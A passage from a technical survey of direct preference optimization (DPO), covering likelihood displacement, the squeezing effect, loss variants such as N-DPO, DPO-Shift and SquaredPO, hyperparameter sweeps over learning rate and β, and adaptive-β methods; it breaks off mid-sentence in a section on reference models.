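In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that each contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

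| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

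Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers, as when a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts to output "Yes". Displacement occurred even with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had skipped SFT, so it doesn't require the long responses, large datasets or SFT stage that earlier work had proposed as causes.

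The explanation lies in the last layer of the network. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. The inner product of the hidden embedding and a token's vector is that token's logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever those two vectors have in common cancels out.

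In a one-dimensional example, the vectors run from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the chosen vector minus the rejected one is −1 − (−2) = 1, which points towards agreement. A small step in that direction raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and lowers that of "Never" twice as much. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes".

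### Refusals and the similarity score

For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. It leads to a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Here H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response, and H_l is the sum along the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition Yuan and colleagues found, but it uses embeddings instead of gradients. It therefore takes much less compute, requiring only one pass of the model over the dataset.

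To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each drawn from a different part of the score's range. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted these changes. The score may predict them partly because it reflects length. Pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected response, and the other two measures don't directly capture that difference.

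In one experiment, DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often, though the training was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Two refusals, like "No" and "Never", have so much in common that the difference between them may have little to do with refusing.

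Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so discarding pairs of this kind might achieve much of the same effect without using embeddings.

### The squeezing effect

A second explanation starts from what happens when training pushes down something that is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. If a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of token l, and the logits are free to move independently, they change by

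$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\ \text{ for every other token } j$$

Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains most. The table shows one step with η = 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
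| C | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Token D's probability could fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, yet A's rose by almost nine points, nearly all of them taken from B and C. If B was the start of a good answer, it lost over 40% of its probability even though the training did not target it. Pushing down A, the likely token, does not cause this kind of loss.

Ren and Sutherland studied the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text, and none of these became more likely during DPO. But the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that puts this much probability on its top tokens can get stuck repeating phrases.

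The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. When both responses continue the same text, the terms in π_j from the two pushes cancel exactly, so the update directly changes only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens. Squeezing can therefore arise only after the two responses diverge, and it cannot explain the single-token experiments. The geometry of the embeddings is the better explanation for those results.

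One odd remedy for squeezing is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one. ChatGPT preferred the new model's answers 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of it. With Claude as the judge, the 69% fell to 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

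### Interference between pairs

According to Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a single gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. For example, a response that wins three of its four comparisons becomes more likely if the model predicts a 60% win rate and less likely if it predicts 80%.

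Most chosen responses appear in only one comparison and win it. Their win rate is therefore 100%, which is always higher than the model predicts, so by this rule they should always become more likely. In an experiment with a single pair, the chosen response did become more likely, and the rejected one became less likely. But when Kim and colleagues took one training step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to correlations in meaning, which cause an update for one response to change the probabilities of others.

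The rule omits such spillovers because the formula behind it includes each response's own gradient but no inner products between the gradients of different responses. This omission also explains how the rule can fail for a single pair, as it did in the experiments with "No" and "Never". The rule is best treated as a baseline from which displacement departs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another reason to expect chosen responses to become less likely. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log ratio of policy to reference equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If SFT has taught the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, they resemble its samples, and almost any change to the policy lowers their log probability on average. This argument depends on that resemblance. The chosen responses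 that gained probability in the low-scoring CHES sets show that a fall is not inevitable.

### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w), to the loss. This term penalises a low probability for the chosen response. In the example at the start of this section, it makes the loss 5λ higher for the policy that made both responses less likely. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering the data did.

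*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for general chat. The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday instructions.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
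| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

With the SFT term, Llama's implicit reward ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The term probably outweighed the preferences, and a smaller λ might have worked better. But the term raised Mistral's average on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.9 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 2.8.

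Im and colleagues propose N-DPO, which penalises any change, up or down, in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. This discourages the model from moving probability out of the pair, but still lets it move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. On Llama, the benchmark average rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 with DPO.

DPO-Shift instead multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a factor f, usually a little below 1. In the opening example, f = 0.95 gives an adjusted margin of 2 + 0.95 × 3 = 4.85 if the chosen response becomes more likely, and −3 + 0.95 × 8 = 4.6 if both responses become less likely. The loss is therefore lower when the chosen response becomes more likely. With f = 1.05, the margins are 5.15 and 5.4, so the loss is lower when both become less likely. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama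 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

A smaller f makes the model worse at separating the two responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, Llama 3 8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with f = 0.5 and 6.74 with f = 0.9. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value beat DPO's 6.88, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. At f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, yet Llama's MT-Bench score at that setting was 6.44, slightly below DPO's. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons on Llama, where a judge model consistently preferred its answers to DPO's when f was close to 1. The judge's prompt also included a reference answer from the dataset and instructions to reward closeness to it, which probably favours a method that keeps chosen responses likely.

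Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO is derived. They replace the KL divergence with

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. For the KL divergence, the penalty uses the function f(t) = t log t, where t is a response's new probability divided by its original probability. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. As a result, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective cuts every response in the dataset to about 37% of its original probability or less. Avoiding this requires a function whose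 lowest point is at t = 1 or above, but they have not proved that this condition is sufficient.

Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. It replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss with the log ratio divided by the ratio. They compared it with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method on the Reddit summaries and measuring win rates against the original model.

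| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell during the first training pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO clearly withstands long training better, but its 51% win rate is hardly an improvement on the original model. This may be partly because its loss flattens early. A rejected response whose log-probability falls by 3 contributes 3 to DPO's margin but about 60 to SquaredPO's, so the pair soon has little effect on the updates. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own loss, so a different β might let the model learn more.

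### Why displacement is often harmless

DPO usually improves chat models even as it makes the chosen responses less likely, and Im and colleagues offer a reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response typically dropped by about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the drop in a response's probability. One token can make a response thousands of times less likely even when the rest of it stays about as likely as before.

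The chosen response may also be mediocre, in which case making it less likely does little harm. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of other chat models, using a reward model as the judge. Raising the probability of chosen responses did not reliably improve the answers. Models that gave chosen responses a high probability were better at recalling facts, but models that gave them a slightly lower probability tended to produce more varied output and better answers to new prompts.

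Lowering the probability of rejected responses may be useful in itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO gradient that raises preferred responses from the part that lowers rejected ones, and finds that the latter helps shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

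### Predictions to test on large models

Different experiments would test the competing explanations. If similarity causes displacement, pairs with more similar responses should show more of it even when their rejected responses are equally likely at the start. If squeezing is the main cause, the starting probability of the rejected response should matter most among equally similar pairs. Ren and Sutherland's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues' had 8 billion. The 35-billion-parameter experiments compared probabilities with answer quality, so they do not separate the two causes.

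The refusal experiment is some evidence against squeezing. The models had written both responses themselves, so the rejected ones were fairly likely to begin with, and squeezing should have been weak. It could still have started once training had made the rejected responses unlikely. Recording when the chosen responses start to become less likely would help settle whether it did.

Another way to test the squeezing explanation is to track where the lost probability goes. Under squeezing, the tokens the model already rates most likely should gain probability at the expense of all others. But one of the warning signs that Shi, Land and colleagues identify is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which means that the distribution is flattening. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that policies with equally good margins can differ in how they spread probability across tokens,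 so a test would have to track the full distribution over tokens as well as the two responses.

Making a model larger might worsen the problem in one way and reduce it in another. Squeezing is stronger when a model is already confident, so it could worsen as models get better at predicting text. But larger models also have longer hidden embeddings, which leave more room to represent two refusals differently, so displacement caused by similarity might shrink.

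## Parameter sweeps of the learning rate and β

A team that has settled on DPO, a dataset and a reference model still has to choose the learning rate and β. Published recipes usually report values that worked for one model on one dataset, and other teams copy them. A parameter sweep tests whether the copied values work well by training the same model many times with different values and comparing the results.

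### How much the settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran such a sweep on five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on Dolci, an open dataset, and then with DPO for one epoch on about 259,000 Dolci preference pairs. For every model, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They added further settings where a model seemed to need them, for a total of 70 runs. Including extra experiments on Llama models and a second dataset, the project used almost 12,000 H100 GPU hours.

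They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Seven are capability benchmarks with fixed answers or rules, covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and the ability to follow exact instructions. The other four are chat benchmarks, in which two language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately judged the quality of open-ended answers.

One of the chat benchmarks gives an Elo rating, which comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's comparisons with a pool of other chat models. It differs from the scores of a reward model only in its scale:

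$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where d is A's lead in points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 174 points correspond to one unit of Bradley–Terry score.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings of the learning rate and β differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. If the best run produced that gain, the worst run ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would win only about a third of comparisons with it.

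### What to select on

The way to choose a setting with the least compute is to pick the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues measured how well this works with a normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting tested and 1 for the worst. Across the five model sizes, the run chosen this way had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the capability benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst run on the chat benchmarks.

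They also compared the full rankings by validation loss and by results, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. With all sizes pooled, the correlation between low validation loss and good results was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for capability.

In an earlier search by the same team, an algorithm tried 20 settings for each model size over a wider range, looking for the lowest validation loss. The settings it found had an average regret of 0.16 on the capability benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. These models had gone through a different form of SFT, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from the main sweep. They suggest that validation loss can help to find a reasonable region for some purposes, even if it cannot rank the settings within it.

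The alternative is to select the setting by benchmark score, but the best setting depends on the benchmark. The table gives the best learning rate, in millionths, and β at each size.

| Model | Best on chat | Best on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 |

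For the two largest models, the learning rate that scored best on the capability benchmarks was ten times the one that scored best on the chat benchmarks. The average correlation between the rankings from two capability benchmarks was only −0.10 to 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for two chat benchmarks. Some of this gap is expected, because the capability benchmarks test different skills, such as mathematics and common sense, while all four chat benchmarks measure roughly the same thing.

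The two judges' rankings of the nine shared settings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 for every model from 1.7 billion parameters up. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Agreement between the judges makes the chat rankings more dependable, but the judges could share a bias, for example towards longer answers.

### Transfer between models and datasets

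Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one would save a lot of compute. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared settings were positively correlated between the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative (−0.72 to −0.13).

For both small models, the best shared setting across all eleven benchmarks was a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01. Its regret was 0.997 at 4 billion parameters, almost the worst of the nine settings, but only 0.287 at 8 billion. The difference in model size therefore doesn't predict how badly a setting will transfer. Settings can also rank differently on models of similar size from different families. The rankings for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of −0.40.

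Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback with the same SFT models. The last two columns give the regret from using one dataset's best setting on the other.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Dolci to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
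| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. Run length may be part of the reason, along with the content of the data. UltraFeedback has only 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 on Dolci, and a higher learning rate may partly make up for a shorter run. Training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate the effect of run length from that of content.

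The team trained each setting with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much of the difference between two settings was due to chance. Two unrelated rankings of nine items will also have a correlation of at least about 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and most of the negative correlations between small and large models are weaker than that. The evidence that settings fail to transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rankings reverse.

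Many of the winning values also lie at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Over all eleven benchmarks, every winning setting for Dolci used the lowest β tested, and every winning setting for UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate. The lowest β in the grid is already a tenth of the original DPO paper's default.

### Runs stopped early

If settings have to be chosen separately for each model and dataset, it helps to spot the bad ones early. After 600 updates, about 30% of the Dolci run, the ranking of settings over all benchmarks already resembled the final one, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at this point was also the best at the end.

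Running nine settings to 30% and finishing only the leader takes as much training as 3.4 full runs instead of nine, not counting evaluation. But the right moment to stop varied. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking at 20% of the run had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, compared with 0.72 at 30%. The early scores come from runs whose learning rate was scheduled to decline over the full length, so a team copying the method should start full-length runs and halt them. A run planned to be short would lower its learning rate sooner.

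Mahadik and colleagues used the recorded runs to simulate search algorithms that choose each new setting based on earlier results. They estimated scores between the tested settings in four ways. With a budget of about 16 full runs, one algorithm, conformalized quantile regression, beat random search under all four, but no algorithm did so with a budget of about two.

### The two roles of β

The sweep shows that settings matter without explaining why. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, offers a partial explanation, starting from the slope of the DPO loss. If Δ is the margin of a preference pair, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its derivative with respect to the margin is

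$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

β appears twice. Inside σ, it determines how large the margin must grow before the pair stops having much effect, which is the role that the derivation from RLHF gives it. In front of σ, it multiplies the whole update. Before training the margin is zero and the slope is −β/2, so under plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would.

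Kruzhilov checked this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training a small adapter on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. As β rose twentyfold, from 0.0005 to 0.01, the average size of the initial gradient rose in proportion to β, to within about 2%.

The usual reading of β is that a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference model. In a real run, a smaller β also makes the updates weaker, and training ends after a limited number of steps. Kruzhilov models the end of training with a threshold τ. A pair stops changing the model once the size of its slope falls below τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise, the falling learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the slope equal to the threshold and solving for the margin gives

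$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; e^{\beta\Delta}=\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

The slope is steepest at the start, where its size is β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the slope starts at or below the threshold τ, and the model learns nothing. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone.

Above that value, increasing β has two opposing effects on the margin Δ*. The logarithm rises from zero, because the updates are strong enough to carry the margin further, but the factor 1/β shrinks, because each pair counts as settled at a smaller margin. Setting the derivative of Δ* with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1. The only solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ. Beyond this peak, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which matches the usual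 interpretation of β.

The next table compares this formula at τ = 0.0006 to runs that used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fixed peak learning rate. With this τ, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is at about 0.0028. The KL divergence is an average per token.

| β | Margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
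| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 for the model trained with β = 0.01 and 0.83 for the one trained with β = 0.002, which fits the usual reading that a lower β lets the model move further. But with β = 0.0005, which should have allowed the most movement, the divergence was only 0.04.

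The formula reproduces the rise and fall but is only roughly accurate. Kruzhilov chose τ to match the position of the peak in these same runs, so that position is not an independent test. Most of the measured margins are about a third of the calculated ones, which are upper limits for a single pair, not averages over many. Margins also still grow in the dead zone, where the mean reached 16 at β = 0.0005, slightly more than at β = 0.2. Because τ depends on the model, the data and the length of training, it has to come from a sweep, so the formula cannot give a team the right β in advance.

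### How far AdamW hides the effect

Language models are normally trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. If β multiplies every gradient by the same factor, it multiplies the estimate too, and the factor cancels. The cancellation is incomplete only because AdamW adds a tiny constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. If m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square with the factor β taken out, and η is the learning rate, the update is

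$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

β disappears from this expression as long as ε/β is much smaller than √v. Kruzhilov estimates that for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the two terms are equal at the start of training when β is about 0.00000065. At that value, the update is half as large as it would otherwise be. At β = 0.01, by the same formula, it loses less than a hundredth of one percent.

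AdamW therefore removes almost all of β's effect on the step size over the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. β still acts inside σ, where a smaller value again lets the policy drift further before the preference pairs' gradients become small. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, policies learned clearly with β at 0.001 but barely moved at one millionth or below.

The theory's dead zone also cannot explain the bad settings in the Qwen3 sweep, because Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW and no β below 0.01. Those runs probably failed for another reason, such as the model moving too far from its starting point.

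### Equal losses, different models

The second part of Kruzhilov's analysis does apply to the sweep, because it concerns the loss itself. The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A policy trained with β = 0.01 to a margin of 100 therefore has the same loss, 0.313, as one trained with β = 0.02 to a margin of 50.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SGD at two settings. The second doubled β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. From the end of the first pass, the validation losses of the two settings never differed by more than about 0.005, and after six passes they were 0.521 and 0.522. But the KL divergence was 0.81 with β = 0.01 and 0.28 with β = 0.02, and the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 48.6% and 62.4%. These are averages over four seeds. With β = 0.02, the standard deviation of the win rate between seeds was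 1.3 points, so the gap in win rates is far too large to be due to chance.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they varied β for Mistral 7B in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. The training curves and validation results looked much alike across values of β, but only β = 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench. Every other value did far worse, in some cases worse than the SFT model.

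Validation loss remains an unreliable guide even when losses are compared only between runs with the same β, which avoids this problem. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates separately within each β, the correlation between low loss and good benchmark results was −0.67 for the smallest model, 0.67 for the largest, and between 0.05 and 0.33 for the rest. They also measured the share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, which does not depend on the scale of β. Its correlation with benchmark results was 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the others. Both measures seem to be unreliable because they test how well a model separates two existing responses, which is a different skill from writing a good new one.

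Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The new loss has the same best policy as the old one, but β no longer scales the updates, and two runs with equal products of β and margin now have different losses. The new loss doesn't produce better models. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the new and old losses gave length-corrected win rates of 55.5% and 54.7% on HelpSteer3, a difference well within the noise of eight seeds. But sweeps are easier to read with the new loss, because the learning rate and β now have separate effects.

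How β scales the updates depends on how the loss is written. The IPO loss given earlier has an initial slope of −β. Kruzhilov writes the same loss divided by β², which makes the initial slope −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first updates larger. Both versions have the same minimum, but two codebases that implement "IPO with β = 0.1" could need different learning rates under plain gradient descent.

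### Adaptive β

Several methods try to avoid the search by adjusting β during training, because different pairs seem to need different values. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from the paper on β-DPO, an early method of this kind. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% for pairs with a small gap in reward between the two responses, but raised it from 7% to 31% for pairs with a large gap.

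β-DPO adjusts β for a whole batch at a time, from a running average of the implicit reward gap. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that this makes it sensitive to the batch size and cannot treat pairs individually. Their method, ε-DPO, picks a value for each pair by estimating what slightly different values of β would have done. Training a model for each value would be far too expensive, so they approximate it from the logits of the policy and the reference model, which DPO has to compute anyway. Moving the policy's logits a little further from the reference model's imitates a smaller β, and moving them a little closer imitates a larger one.

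ε-DPO uses β/(1 + ε) for a preference pair if the chosen response is easier to distinguish from the rejected one under the smaller β and harder under the larger one. It uses β/(1 − ε) if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO beat β-DPO and most DPO variants on chat benchmarks.

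The method still needs an initial β, and it adds ε, which controls how fast β can change. With ε = 0.01, β would fall by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps if every pair favoured a smaller β. Over 2,000 steps, β could reach almost any value, so the best ε may well depend on the length of training.

Other methods build on SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by at least γ, where both β and γ are tunable. Fan and colleagues found that lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs with a small gap, but made almost no difference on pairs with a large gap. They attribute this contrast to the data, but they also used β = 2 for the small-gap pairs and β = 10 for the large-gap pairs. The target difference in average log-probability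 is γ/β, so at γ = 6 it was 3 for the small-gap pairs and 0.6 for the large-gap pairs. That alone could account for much of the contrast.

ξ-DPO replaces the difference between the two scores with a ratio. If the average log-probabilities are −0.9 and −1.1, the ratio is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1. β cancels out, leaving only the target ratio ξ to set. The user chooses ξ before training from the distribution of ratios. They use the 90th to 95th percentile if a strong reward model selected the pairs and the gaps are small, and the 97th to 99.9th if a weaker one did and the gaps are large. This simplifies tuning, because looking up a percentile takes much less compute than a training run, but the user still has to decide which kind of dataset they have.

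Liao and colleagues keep β fixed and adapt γ. Their method, RMiPO, sets a smaller margin when the prompt raises the likelihood of the chosen response much more than that of the rejected one. It also replaces the single γ with a lower and an upper bound. They justify adapting γ alone by arguing that β only rescales the gradient. In SimPO, however, changing β also changes the target gap γ/β, so the two cannot be tuned separately.

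In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) learn a scale for each prompt and divide the implicit reward gap by it. The scale must lie between ½ and 2, so the effective β for each prompt stays between half and double a fixed β that someone still has to choose. Learning the scale requires five auxiliary DPO models, each trained on four fifths of the prompts, which takes as much training as four more full runs, enough for a small sweep. With Llama 3.1 8B, their best version had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4% for DPO. That version also used labels for how strongly people preferred a response and corrected for length, so the learned scale may account for only part of the gain.

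Using different values of β within one batch also changes how much weight each pair has in the gradient. AdamW cancels a factor that all the gradients share, but it does not cancel differences between pairs, because it works on the gradient of the whole batch. A pair whose β is twice as large as another's therefore starts with twice the weight. This hardly matters for ε-DPO, whose values within a batch are nearly equal, but with a learned scale between ½ and 2, one pair can start with four times the weight of another. Part of any gain could come from this reweighting and not from a better-chosen KL penalty.

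These methods mostly move the tuning problem to another parameter, which helps if the new one is easier to set. Fan and colleagues report that results hardly change as ξ varies within the recommended range. But none of the methods chooses the learning rate, whose best value varied most in the Qwen3 sweep. Over all eleven benchmarks on Dolci, the best β was 0.01 at every model size, while the best learning rate fell by a factor of 20 from the 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one.

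## Experiments that change the reference model

The best β also depends on the reference model, and many teams never choose one. The runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) used the training libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL, which froze a copy of the starting model and used it as the reference.

By default, the reference model is the checkpoint from which training starts, and it also sets the baseline for each pair's margin and represents the distribution that the policy should stay near. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* includes DPO runs from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from an SFT checkpoint. The reference model changes along with the starting point, so either could cause a difference between these runs.

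### The baseline for each pair

Let a model's gap G for a preference pair be its log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The margin in the DPO loss is then the difference between two gaps:

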